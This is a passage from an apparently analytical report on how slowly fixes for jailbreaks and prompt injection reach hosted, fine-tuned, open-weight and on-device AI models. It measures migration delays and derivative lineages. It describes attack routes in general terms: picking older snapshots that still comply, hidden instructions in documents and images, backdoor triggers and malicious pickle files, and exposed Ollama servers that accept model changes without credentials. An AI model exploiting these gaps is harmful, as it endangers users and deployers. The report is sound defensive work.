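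Migrating usually took little work. In 94 per cent of migrations, programmers had to edit the program itself, because they had written the model's name into the code instead of keeping it in a separate settings file. For applications that only send prompts to a model, the median change added six lines. The median was 63 lines for applications that let the model use tools and 155 for those that let it search a collection of documents. It was 693 for the 62 fine-tuned applications, because a new base model makes the fine-tuned version useless. Yet fine-tuned applications were late slightly less often than the simple ones, and adding six lines may take a few minutes, so the amount of work doesn't explain why so many projects waited.

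Nor did retirement drive customers away, as only 8 per cent of migrations went to another provider.

### Whether longer notice helps

Kim attributes much of the lateness to short notice. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice for its models, and 89 per cent of migrations came after shutdown. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, 13 per cent did. In Kim's statistical model of all the OpenAI and Anthropic retirements, doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by roughly 60 per cent. The coefficient on the logarithm of the notice period is −1.36 after correction, so doubling the notice multiplies the odds by 2^−1.36, or about 0.39.

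This probably overstates what longer notice alone would do. The Assistants API was a set of functions for building applications, and leaving it meant rewriting code instead of changing a name. Kim acknowledges that this may have made people plan ahead. Its retirement is also the only one in the statistical model with a year's notice. OpenAI announced several others about six months ahead, and the share of migrations that were late ranged from 59 per cent for a preview of GPT-4 Turbo to 97 per cent for a preview of GPT-4 with vision. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest notice of the Claude models, at 114 days, and 98 per cent of its migrations were late, compared with 79 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, which had 62 days. Across the 13 retirements taken one by one, the correlation between notice and lateness is −0.53, with a p-value of 0.06. A year's notice may well lead to fewer late migrations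 than two months' notice, but there is little sign here that six months' notice does.

A shutdown date that moves seems to have little effect. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March 2026 to 1 June. Programmers moved away from the model at a fairly steady 23 to 29 commits a week from February to July, with no rush before either date. After three of Anthropic's retirements, by contrast, the number of commits in the first week was 25 times what it had been before.

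### What late migration means for attacks

In the weeks after a model is shut down, applications that still call it get only errors. This harms their users, but attackers can't exploit the model either, for example by planting instructions in an email. The security risk comes earlier, while the old model still responds and the deployer could already have switched to a better one. Kim's results suggest that many deployers don't switch until that period is over.

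Kim left out commits made more than 30 days before a retirement was announced, so a project that adopted each new model within a week of its release would not appear in the figures. Projects that never replaced the retired model, or replaced it without naming it in the commit message, are also missing. The 82 per cent is a share only of the migrations that happened around a retirement and could be identified on GitHub, and companies that keep their code private may behave differently.

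Kim also studied moves that the provider forced, and nobody has made a comparable count of how quickly deployers move to a safer snapshot when the old one still works. They might be quicker if they knew that an attack was public and aimed at their own users, but they might equally be slower, since most deployers in Kim's study did not act in time even when there was a fixed date on which their product would stop working.

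Programmers named a deliberately pinned, dated snapshot as the immediate cause of the failure in only 6 of the 118 genuine migrations on which both readers agreed. Most of the delay seems to come from neglect, because somebody typed a model's name into a program once and had no reason to look at it again. A bank that follows the FINOS control, by contrast, at least knows which version it runs.

### Old models that anyone can still choose

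Keeping old versions on sale also lets people who want to misuse a model choose among versions. In August 2026 TechCrunch reported that older Claude models, which Anthropic was still selling, produced content that newer ones refused. At the beginning of December 2026 Anthropic listed 16 active models, the oldest of which was Haiku 4.5 from October 2025. An attacker can try each one and use whichever complies. Even if every honest deployer moved to the newest version, attackers could still use the old ones.

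An attacker who targets the users of an application, such as an email assistant, has to attack whatever model it runs, so faster migration protects those users. In a misuse attack, the attacker can choose the old snapshot, so the host has to withdraw it or put a better filter around it. Microsoft partly limits access by closing a model to new customers after 12 months, but existing customers can keep using it, including any who misuse it.

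People who use a product built on a hosted model may know little about the version it runs on. In 2025, the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found that it would discuss sexual topics and where to find knives and matches. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three months earlier. It suspended FoloToy's access for breaking its policies but left the snapshot unchanged for other customers. The case is weak evidence that an old version was to blame, because the testers got these answers in conversation, without a published attack, and did not put the same questions to a toy running on GPT-5. But a parent who bought the bear had no way to update it and probably didn't know that there was a choice of model.

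### How fixed a pinned version is

Pinning assumes that a snapshot's name always leads to the same system. Ristea and Mavroudis tested this with the system fingerprint, the short code mentioned earlier, which OpenAI says identifies the set-up that produced an answer. From 11 March to 10 May 2026, they sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names (four dated snapshots and two aliases). Each measurement used 100 identical requests from the same account, with the randomness settings held constant. They collected 69,600 codes, or 11,600 for each name.

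No model name returned a stable code. The most stable, a GPT-4o snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and the most common appeared with 18.8 per cent of its answers. The GPT-4.1 snapshot from April 2025 returned 163. The researchers changed nothing on their side, so the variation must have come from OpenAI's.

A change in the code doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI altered the weights. The code can change with the hardware or the software that runs the model, and a large service may spread requests over many slightly different machines. OpenAI has never published exactly what the code covers and is now phasing it out. The study also didn't measure whether the answers changed in ways that would matter to a user or an attacker. It does establish that an outsider can't use OpenAI's label to confirm that a dated snapshot is still the system somebody tested last month.

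Providers' documentation doesn't fill the gap. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, examined whether 7 model developers and 6 hosting companies publish enough information to connect a published safety evaluation to the system customers use. This requires a named version that the developer evaluated, an API identifier that shows which version is responding, and a clear account of which changes lead to a new evaluation. None of the 13 provided all three. In the paper's small tests, DeepSeek V3 also behaved differently depending on which service ran it, and one service behaved differently depending on the language of the request.

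A deployer may also be unable to tell whether the host has made a service-side fix, such as putting a new filter around its pinned snapshot. Suppose a bank reads about a new attack, tries it on its pinned model and finds that it fails. The host may have blocked it, or the attack may work only on some attempts. The bank would have to repeat the test many times, and do so again whenever the host might have changed something.

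### The longest a pinned application can wait

Three events can end the period in which a published attack works on a pinned application. The deployer can move to a version that resists it, the host can put an effective service-side fix around the old snapshot, or the provider can retire the snapshot. Let m, s and r be the times from publication until each of these. The attack then works for as long as the shortest of them:

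delay = min(m, s, r)

Suppose an attack that worked on Claude Opus 4.8 but not on Fable 5.2 had become public on 9 November 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Anthropic gives 28 May 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Opus 4.8, so an email assistant pinned to that model would stay open to the attack for at least 200 days if nobody did anything. It would be exposed for 30 days if its maker took that long to switch it to Fable 5.2, or for ten days if Anthropic took that long to train a filter against the attack and apply it to Opus 4.8. The filter would protect the assistant even if its maker never heard of the problem.

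Pinning affects only m, so it delays fixes that arrive as new weights, but the host can still act. For a misuse attack through the API, m doesn't matter because the attacker will not move to a version that refuses. The delay is then the shorter of s and r.

When a deployer neglects its application and the host adds no fix, r alone sets the limit. A hosted snapshot differs in this way from most old software, which can run unpatched on somebody's computer for decades. Deployers seldom know the limit in advance, because Anthropic's "not sooner than" dates set a minimum life for a model but no maximum. Haiku 4.5 passed its date in October 2026 and was still active at the start of December. Only a deprecation notice sets the actual retirement date, as when Anthropic announced on 23 November that Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027.

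A model can also stay in use, or return, after its shutdown date. OpenAI offers some customers dedicated computers on which they may be able to keep using a model after that date, and a reseller with a later shutdown date keeps the snapshot available to its own customers. Anthropic preserves the weights of its retired models and hopes to make the models publicly available again someday. If it does so without new safeguards, attacks that stopped working on the retirement date could work again.

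## Fine-tuned derivatives and downloaded copies

A provider can retire a hosted model for all its customers on one day. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) reports that by June 2026, providers had shut down all the closed models used in 1,348 research papers, so nobody could repeat the papers' experiments on those models through an official service. But anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it for as long as they have a computer that will load it.

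The upstream developer can't filter or retire a copy on somebody else's computer, so a published attack works until the person running the copy installs a filter or moves to a better version. If the copy is a derivative, a better version may not exist until somebody makes one.

### How people make derivatives

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, hosts more than two million of them. Many are derivatives of a few well-known parent models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1. Alibaba's Qwen models had 151,448 by the summer of 2026, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research.

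Full fine-tuning adds changes T to the parent's weights θ, so the derivative's weights are θ + T. The derivative's maker saves these weights as a new file, which has no further connection to the parent's file. Somebody else can then fine-tune the derivative, and *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) represents the result as a tree in which each model starts from the parameters of the one above it.

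An adapter keeps the changes in a separate, much smaller file. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a grid of weights W unchanged and learns two thin grids, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. B has r columns and A has r rows, and keeping r small keeps the file small. In *Heirloom* (2026), a study of personalised models for phones, an adapter with r = 16 holds 17.4 million numbers in 35 megabytes. The model it belongs to has 1.7 billion weights, and one copy of that model can work with many adapters.

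Merging needs no training. The maker averages the weights of several models with the same structure. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models in the family of a single Qwen model, some of them made by merging more than once.

Other derivatives are compressed copies. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) describes three compression methods. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, pruning removes the less important weights, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. In a sample of the most popular models, quantised models made up 12.2 per cent of downloads in 2025 and merged models 1.3 per cent, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025).

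Weaknesses in a released parent often carry over to the models fine-tuned from it, as Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away*.

### Why a fix to the parent does not reach the derivative

Suppose the developer fixes the parent model by retraining it, which changes the weights from θ to θ + F. The derivative's weights are still θ + T, so its maker has to find a way to incorporate F.

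The surest way to carry a fix into a derivative is to repeat the fine-tuning on the new parent, which requires the original training examples, suitable hardware and somebody who knows how the first round was done. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) tests a shortcut that adds the old changes T to the new parent without any training, giving θ + F + T. Changes taken from a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.0 raised the basic Llama 3.1 model's accuracy on a set of hard science questions by 10.7 percentage points, and the resulting model beat Meta's own fine-tuned Llama 3.1. The shortcut works best when the two parents are close enough that models whose weights lie on a straight line between theirs also perform well. The derivative's maker would still have to retry the attack, because a good score on science questions doesn't establish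 that the fix survived the addition.

An adapter is already a separate file, which should make it easier to move, but BA was trained to correct the old W. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) warns of a significant drop in performance when makers attach an old adapter to an updated model. The paper proposes a way to train adapters that keep working after an update, and tests it on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. Those tests don't measure whether a safety fix in the new model still works with the adapter attached. Sometimes the adapter doesn't fit at all. In one upgrade in *Heirloom*, the new model has fewer layers than the old one, most of them of a different type, and divides text into different units. *ReLoRA* (2026) lists improved safety as one reason to update a base model, and notes that the update may invalidate the adapters customers have trained for it.

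Merging models can dilute a fix. If one of two parents contains the fix's weight change F and the other doesn't, their average contains F/2, which may not give half the protection. Arif and colleagues' add-on patches lost their effect on toxic language when averaged in a similar way.

The maker then has to test the rebuilt model because, like a new snapshot of a hosted model, it may do some of the old work worse. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured how often a newer version of a model misjudged whether a document answered a search query when the older version had judged correctly. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, the rate was only 2.3 per cent with one prompt, but another prompt gave much higher rates for nearly all model families. Other software may also depend on the model's exact output. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk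 modelling* (2026) gives the example of an insurer whose own model uses numbers that a purchased model computes from text. A new version of the purchased model can produce different numbers for the same text, so the insurer may have to retrain its own model.

Updating a software library is usually simpler. A library is code that many programs share, for example to read image files. A program's maker lists the libraries the program needs, often with version numbers, and can take a security fix by changing 2.4.1 to 2.4.2, running the tests and publishing a new release. Updates sometimes break things, and *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) notes that many projects put them off for that reason. But the maker's code stays separate from the library and survives the change, whereas in a fully fine-tuned model the maker's work and the parent's are mixed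 in the same numbers.

### One fixed parent and five makers

An invented example shows how the work adds up. A developer releases an open-weight model in January. A software company fine-tunes it to summarise medical records. A volunteer compresses the medical model to run on an ordinary office server, and a supplier builds the compressed file into a product for clinics. A programmer fine-tunes the January model to write code, and a hospital's technical staff merge the medical and coding models.

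In June, a researcher finds that hidden text in a document can make the January model reveal other documents it is reading. The developer publishes fixed weights on 1 July.

| Maker | Has to wait for | Work | Days | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical company | Fixed parent | Fine-tune again, test the attack and the summaries | 45 | 15 August |
| Volunteer | New medical model | Compress again, test | 5 | 20 August |
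| Clinic supplier | New compressed file | Replace the file, test the product, release it | 26 | 15 September |
| Programmer | Fixed parent | Fine-tune again, test the attack and the code | 91 | 30 September |
| Hospital staff | New medical and coding models | Merge again, test | 10 | 10 October |

The delays along a chain add up, so the clinic product is ready after 45 + 5 + 26 = 76 days, and the clinics still have to install it. A merged model's delay depends on its slowest parent, so here it takes max(45, 91) + 10 = 101 days.

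These dates assume that everybody hears about the fix and acts on it. If each of the three makers between the fixed parent and the clinic had a 50% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the fix would reach the product one time in eight. But the supplier doesn't have to wait for the others. It could compress the new medical model itself if the volunteer has lost interest, or put a filter in front of the old one.

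If the attack were a jailbreak instead, none of this work would stop somebody who had kept the January file.

### What the upstream developer can still do

The developer can publish the fixed weights under a new name, but then people have to find out about them and switch. It can also replace the files at the old address. Software that loads the model from that address gets the new files at its next download, unless its maker has pinned a particular revision, which Banyongrakkul and colleagues report only 12 per cent of projects do. The fix can therefore reach some products without any work by their makers, but it can also change how those products behave without warning. It doesn't reach derivatives, or copies that a company downloaded once and now loads from its own server.

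Developers can also put a warning on the model's page, require people to accept conditions before downloading, or take the files down, but others may have copied them by then. Among models uploaded to Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, Longpre and colleagues found two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. The two copies accounted for 3.5 per cent of downloads of that year's uploads, more than DeepSeek's R1.

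A developer that wants a fix to spread might do best to contact the people who repackage its models. Three groups that mainly convert models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22 per cent of downloads in the same period. If they rebuilt their files promptly, many users who never visit the developer's page would at least find the fixed version.

### How often projects replace a model

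Banyongrakkul and colleagues measured how often developers change the models in their software. They searched GitHub for code that loads models from Hugging Face and selected 323 well-maintained Python projects with 4,988 releases in total. Starting when each project first used a model, they compared each release with the next to see whether models or ordinary libraries had changed. Models changed in 406 of 2,814 comparisons (14.4 per cent) and libraries in 1,073 (38.1 per cent).

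Most changes to models were additions. Of 1,426 individual changes, 1,263 added a model or used an existing one in another place, 119 removed one, and only 44 replaced one model with another. Among projects where the number of models grew, the typical project ended with twice as many as it started with.

Projects also rarely replace one library with another. Such replacements made up 50 of 14,413 library changes, but 5,608 were updates to a new version of the same library. The researchers found no practical way to identify such updates for models. Only 86 of the 539 models in their data had any sign of a version in the name.

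Makers rarely gave security as a reason for changing a model or library. They explained 328 of the changes to models, most often by the need for a new function (120 changes) or for better testing (107), such as adding a second model to check the output of the first. They mostly replaced models to save computing power, time or storage. None of the five groups of reasons for changing models concerned security. Makers also explained 60 changes to libraries, and security and policy together accounted for 3 of them.

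The study offers only limited evidence about jailbreak fixes. It could not detect new weights published under an unchanged name, or models named in a separate settings file, and makers left most changes unexplained. The model that projects added most often was BERT, a text-analysis model from 2018 that has no refusals for a jailbreak to overcome. The low rate of replacement does suggest that few projects have a routine for updating models that could deliver a fix. It doesn't show that makers ignored fixes, because the researchers did not record whether a safer version was available.

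### Public warnings about flawed models

Users of some models have a public warning to act on. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) started from 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged by January 2026. The flaws are mostly unsafe file formats, not jailbreaks. A file in Python's pickle format can contain commands that run as soon as a program opens it, so a malicious model can take over the computer that loads it. The other flaws are hidden triggers built into a model's structure and unsafe operations that execute while the model is running.

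The researchers searched GitHub for the flagged models' names and found 3,757 of them in the code of 5,040 projects. Some of these references are probably harmless, since the most frequent was to a model that Hugging Face made for automated tests. The flagged models had 419 derivatives, 43 of which the database had also flagged.

One of the flagged models, which classifies text as positive or negative, appeared in 449 projects and 82 public applications, and people had fine-tuned 24 derivatives from it. A maker can easily fix the problem by saving the same weights in a safer format called SafeTensors, without retraining. But 20 of the 24 derivatives had kept the old format, and most of the 24 had never been scanned. The warning stayed on the original model's page, where someone downloading a derivative might never see it.

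The old format only makes it possible for malicious commands to get in, and the other 20 derivatives may contain none. The researchers also counted what was in use but didn't track repairs over time, so we can't calculate an average delay from their figures. Still, removing a jailbreak from a derivative takes much more work than saving a file in another format, and there is little reason to expect these makers would have done it sooner.

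### Missing version records

Even a maker who wants to update a derivative may not know which version of the parent model it came from. Ajibode and colleagues examined 52,227 language models on Hugging Face in 2024, traced them to 299 base models and found 148 ways of naming them. About 41 per cent of the changes to weight files appeared neither in the model's name nor in its documentation, so a developer could have fixed a model without its users being able to tell. Version numbers, where they existed, were of limited help, because new major versions involved more changes than new minor ones but not significantly different kinds of change.

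The site has grown enormously since then, and these shares may have changed. Two years later, Banyongrakkul and colleagues found a shortage of version numbers, which suggests that naming, at least, hasn't improved much.

A fix can be delayed even before the parent model's files change. Many developers keep their training code on GitHub and publish the finished weights on Hugging Face. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025), in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, compared activity on the two sites for 325 families of models. Changes on GitHub showed up on Hugging Face after 16 days on average, and some never did. The researchers matched the timing of activity but didn't trace individual fixes, so the average is only a rough guide to how long a fix would take.

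### How much use old open-weight models still get

Download counts suggest that many people keep using old models, which makes slow updating matter more. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists the most downloaded open language models as of 23 May 2026. Among those with seven to nine billion weights, a version of Llama 3.1 from July 2024 ranked first, with 152 million downloads. A version of Llama 2 from 2023 was still ninth, with 31 million.

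Lifetime download totals favour older models, so counts for a single recent period are more informative. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), none of the 25 most downloaded models between January and August 2026 was released that year. Using Hugging Face's figures, theCUBE Research reports that downloads are concentrated among smaller, older models that companies have already built into their products. Some of these convert text into numbers for a search engine and have no safeguards for a jailbreak to defeat.

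Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report more than 500 million downloads in 2025 of Llama 3.1 and 3.2, both released in 2024. Lambert and Brand, who filter out suspicious spikes in the earlier data, count only 476 million for all Llama models up to March 2026, so the totals depend heavily on the method. They also found that 11 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026 were built on Llama models, although Meta had released few models in the preceding year. People were therefore still building on old models, and any weakness in those models could pass to the derivatives.

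Download counts can overstate or understate how much a model is used. Longpre and colleagues attribute much of the traffic for models from before 2023 to outdated software that fetches them automatically and never really uses them. But a company may also download a model once and run it for thousands of employees.

Some evidence points to a much faster turnover. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many hosted models. Lambert and Brand report that Llama's share of its open-model traffic fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August. Their data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so a little Llama traffic may have remained. Hugging Face (2026) puts the average period of engagement with a new open model at about six weeks.

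Both patterns can hold at once. OpenRouter customers can switch models by editing a name, and many evidently do when a better one appears. Switching takes more work for a company that has built a downloaded model into a product, and its use of that model doesn't show up in OpenRouter's traffic. As a model becomes less popular, fewer people are exposed to attacks on its users, but someone who wants to misuse it needs only one old copy that is still online.

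## Models that run on phones, computers and other products

Some models run on the user's own phone, computer or car instead of a provider's servers. Every fix, including a better filter, has to reach the device as a file, and how it gets there depends on who can send it.

| Where the model comes from | Who can replace it | When the device gets the new one |
|---|---|---|
| An app that contains it | The app's maker | When the phone installs a new version of the app |
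| The operating system or browser | Apple, Google or Microsoft | With a system update, or in the background |
| A download the user chose | The user | When the user downloads a new model |
| A finished product, such as a car or toy | The product's maker | When the maker's update reaches the product, if it can |

### What attackers gain from a small model

A phone has far less memory than a server, so its models are small. *Are We There Yet?* (Yan, 2025) found that only models with fewer than four billion weights ran successfully on powerful phones. They took more than 30 seconds to produce meaningful output, while a cloud service took less than 10 and produced better output. Phones have improved since, but the versions of Gemini Nano built into Google's Chrome browser still have about two or four billion weights. In *Gemini Nano*, Google suggests that apps pass complex requests to a larger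 model in the cloud. Somebody who wants help with a weapon therefore has little reason to jailbreak a phone's model when much larger open-weight models run on an ordinary PC.

An attack on users depends less on the model's capability than on what the model can read and do. Google's *About Android AICore* lists features that suggest replies in WhatsApp, summarise recordings and detect scam messages. Strangers write many of the messages these features process. If a fraudster found wording that got a fraudulent message past the scam detector, the same wording might work on every phone with that version of the model.

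Google also gives app makers ready-made code that lets Gemini Nano use tools over several steps, so an app can have the model act on what it reads. Li reports in *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones* that Google's newest assistant features include automated tasks in more than 40 apps. Those features require a recent Gemini Nano on the phone, although some of the work may happen on Google's servers.

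### Models inside apps

If a translation app contains a small open-weight model and the model's developer publishes corrected weights, the app's maker has to compress them for phones, test them and submit a new version to the app store. The store checks the new version before phones download it. If the maker has closed or lost interest, the fix doesn't reach users. A phone may also miss the fix if its owner has turned off automatic updates or it has no storage left. A store can stop offering an abandoned app, but the copies already on people's phones usually keep working.

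*Smart at what cost?* (Almeida, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2021) examined 16,653 of the most popular free Android apps and extracted 1,666 models from 342 of them. Google Play lets makers deliver large files separately from the app, but none of these models were delivered that way, so fixing one would have required a new release of the whole app. Another 35 apps contained AI software but encrypted or disguised their models, or downloaded them later, so a few makers may have had a quicker way to deliver fixes. About a tenth of the extracted models used Caffe, a framework superseded in 2017.

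Li, Dang and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications*, searched an archive of 7.3 million Android apps and found 56,682 that used AI. Four fifths of these had received five updates or fewer. The researchers then compared successive versions of apps using a short code, computed from each model file, that changes whenever the file does. Of 23,466 apps, 4,818 had been updated at least once, and 2,225 of those had a recorded change of model. That is 46 per cent of the updated apps and about 9 per cent of all 23,466.

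The true share may be higher, because an archive can miss versions, but a file may have changed for reasons unrelated to security. Both studies describe apps from before language models were common on phones. The models Almeida and colleagues found did jobs such as detecting a face or a bank card. The figures are better evidence of how rarely makers replaced a model than of how they would respond to a published attack. *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (2025), a study of Android apps built on language models, still describes keeping up with model updates as a maintenance challenge.

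### Models supplied by the operating system or browser

Apple's operating system comes with one on-device language model that apps share. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* explains that the model changes when the user installs a new system version, most recently iOS 26.4 and iOS 27. Versions 26.0 to 26.3 all used the same model, according to Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions*. Apple released version 26.0 in September 2025 and version 26.4 on 24 March 2026. A weakness in the model's weights could therefore have lasted six months, even for someone who installed every update on the day it came out.

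App makers can't pin Apple's model as they can a hosted one. Apple keeps the previous model available only during its beta programme, so that makers can compare the two. Once a user installs the new operating system, every app that relies on the shared model gets the new version, whether or not the app's maker has tested it. Users can keep the old model by not updating their phones.

An app maker who can't wait for new weights can change the instructions that the app gives the model. Apple says that changing instructions written into the app requires a new release, whereas an app that fetches them from the maker's server can get new ones when it opens. Written instructions are a weak defence, but new instructions fetched this way could reach phones the same day without a system update.

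On Android, Google updates the model separately from the apps that use it. A system service called AICore downloads Gemini Nano, shares it among apps and applies safety filters to its inputs and outputs. Google can send a fix to the phone in the background, with no work by the app's maker. For up to three days, the phone keeps the old model alongside the new one. If the update fails, the phone can switch back to the old model, which lacks the fix.

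Chrome on a computer works in much the same way. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), the browser checks for a new version of Gemini Nano each time it starts, downloads the complete model while the old one keeps running, and then switches without interrupting the user. Someone who leaves the browser open for three weeks may wait that long for the check. Websites can't see which version of the model they are using, but the user can look it up on an internal Chrome page. Microsoft updates Phi Silica, the small language model on its Copilot+ PCs, through Windows Update, with separate packages for different makers' processors.

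### What stops a system-supplied fix

Users can turn off Chrome's model in a setting, which also removes it and stops Chrome from downloading or updating it, Google told 9to5Google (2026). Chrome also deletes the model when the disk is nearly full, or when the user goes 30 days without meeting conditions such as using it. A new download then needs about 20 gigabytes of free space, Android Authority reports, although the model takes up only about four. Deletions and blocked downloads do little to help an attacker, because they leave the computer with no model instead of an old one. Chrome skips the initial disk-space check when it updates a model that is already installed.

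A full iPhone is different. If the owner has no room for the system update, the old model stays and keeps working.

Old hardware can also hold back an update. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* lists three generations of Gemini Nano in use at once for custom prompts. Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold7, a 2025 phone, has the second generation, the Galaxy S26 has the third, and the Galaxy Z Fold8 has the fourth. Some phones do get a newer generation than the one they came with. In October 2025 the Android Developers Blog (2025) called the third generation the latest and named the Pixel 10 as the phone that ran it. The Pixel 9, from 2024, now has it too. For phones that can't run a newer generation, Google has to prepare each fix again for the older model. If an attack worked on all three generations, Google would need three corrected models.

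### Adapters tied to one version

Some apps specialise the shared model with an adapter, a small file of extra weights. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* tells developers to train a separate adapter for each version of its training kit, because each kit contains the model for a particular range of operating system versions. An adapter takes up about 160 megabytes, and training one for a complex task requires at least 5,000 examples.

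Unlike the maker of a fine-tuned derivative, the maker of an Apple adapter can't keep using an old model indefinitely. When the user updates the system, Apple's model is replaced, and the old adapter doesn't work with the new one. The user gets the fix but loses the app's specialised function, at least until the maker trains another adapter.

Apple has since ended the arrangement. The last training kit doesn't work with iOS 27, and a reply in the developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* confirms that Apple no longer supports adapters from that version on. App makers that depended on an adapter can try to get the same result with instructions and tools. If they put their own model in the app instead, they will have to deliver every future fix to it themselves.

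Chrome also needs new adapter weights for every new base model. Google supplies both the base model and the adapter weights for functions such as proofreading, so it can prepare them together. Preparing the weights still adds work before those functions can use a corrected model.

### Models that users download themselves

Ollama is a free program that people use to download open-weight models and run them on their own machines. To fix one of these models, a developer has to publish new weights, someone has to convert them to a format Ollama can use, and the machine's owner has to download the result. If the new model has the same name as the old one, the owner only has to repeat the download command, but if the name is different, the owner also has to change any software that calls the old model. Nobody can push the new model to the machine, and an owner who never hears of the problem has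 no reason to look for a fix.

Most such copies are invisible from outside. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, explains in *Silent Brothers* that Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but owners can open it to the internet by changing one setting. SentinelLABS worked with the internet-scanning company Censys to look for these open servers, and The Hacker News (2026) reported their results in January. Other counts include those in Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), the blog post *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* and *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory from the security company Cyera.

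| Count | When | Open Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys, all servers seen at least once | 293 days in 2025 | 175,108 |
| Censys, on a single day | September 2025 | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, one search | April 2026 | Over 25,000 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | About 300,000 |

The largest figures overstate how many servers an attacker could use on a given day. Of the servers SentinelLABS found, 36 per cent appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. That core is close in size to the single-day count and the count from the April search. Censys removed machines that looked like decoys set up to study attackers, then sent two harmless questions to the remaining 10,600. Only 1,500 of them answered even one.

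These servers mostly run a few well-known families of models. Llama ranked first, Qwen2 second and Gemma2 third, whether SentinelLABS counted servers, observations or days. Google had released Gemma 2's successor, Gemma 3, in March 2025, near the start of the scan. A family name can cover several releases, so the ranking doesn't show which exact weights were running. In a sample of 254 servers in the European Union in April 2026, the most common models were a small Llama 3.2 and SmolLM2, both from 2024, followed by the much newer GLM-4.7-Flash. Owners evidently download new models, but the average number of models per server rose from three to four during the SentinelLABS scan, which suggests that many owners add a model without deleting an old one, as the makers of Python projects do.

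About 48 per cent of the servers advertised the ability to call tools, and 22 per cent could process images, in which an attacker can hide instructions. But an outdated model is often a smaller problem than open access. Anyone who can reach an open server connected to a company's documents may be able to ask it to summarise them, without a jailbreak. Preventing this requires a password rather than a corrected model.

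The same open access would let a stranger replace the model. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* confirmed on a private server that Ollama deletes a model on request without asking for credentials. Ollama's interface also accepts commands to download a model. In principle, a well-meaning researcher could install corrected weights on thousands of machines. But this would alter other people's computers without permission, and an attacker could use the same commands to install a worse model.

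Warning the owners is also difficult. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16 to 19 per cent of the servers, depending on the method. A cloud company can shut down a customer's server, but no equivalent authority exists for a home computer.

### Fixes to the program around the model

Ollama itself is ordinary software, and its makers release updates. Malware Patrol sampled 4,400 open servers and found that only about 7 per cent ran the latest stable release. The most common version, 0.5.7, accounted for 13 per cent. Some owners evidently fail to update even the program, although doing so requires no retraining and rarely changes how a model behaves.

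A flaw in Ollama in 2026 also showed how an available fix can go unnoticed. An outsider could use three requests to make the program leak whatever was in its memory, including other people's conversations and passwords. According to Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*, a Cyera researcher reported the flaw on 2 February, and Ollama shared a fix on 25 February without marking it as a security update. The researcher objected the next day that owners would not know they needed it. Many companies rely on public identification numbers to find out what to patch, and the flaw did not receive one until 28 April, 62 days after the fix.

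A patch was available to the owners in that case, but they had not received a warning. People running an AI model could likewise miss a fix for a jailbreak, particularly if the developer publishes the new weights as a general improvement.

### Cars, toys and medical devices

Fixing a model built into a product usually involves more companies. The model's developer corrects it, a supplier may adapt it to the product's chip, and the product's maker tests it in the product and releases an update. A carmaker might send the update over a mobile network or install it at the next workshop visit. A toy without an internet connection may have no way to receive one. The corrected model may also be too large for the product's memory, which the maker chose to fit the original.

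If a maker goes out of business, it may be impossible to update its products even when a corrected model exists. Many products accept only software digitally signed by the maker, so outsiders can't supply a replacement. The talking bear Kumma depended on a hosted model, and OpenAI could cut off its maker's access. A bear with the model in its own memory would have kept talking, and an owner who learned of the problem could only have switched it off.

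Makers of medical devices need the regulator's permission for some changes. In the United States, most bring a device to market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, a route called 510(k). If they later make a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, they have to apply again. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time a maker takes to answer its questions. Retraining can alter a model's results in many cases at once, so new weights can easily require a new application.

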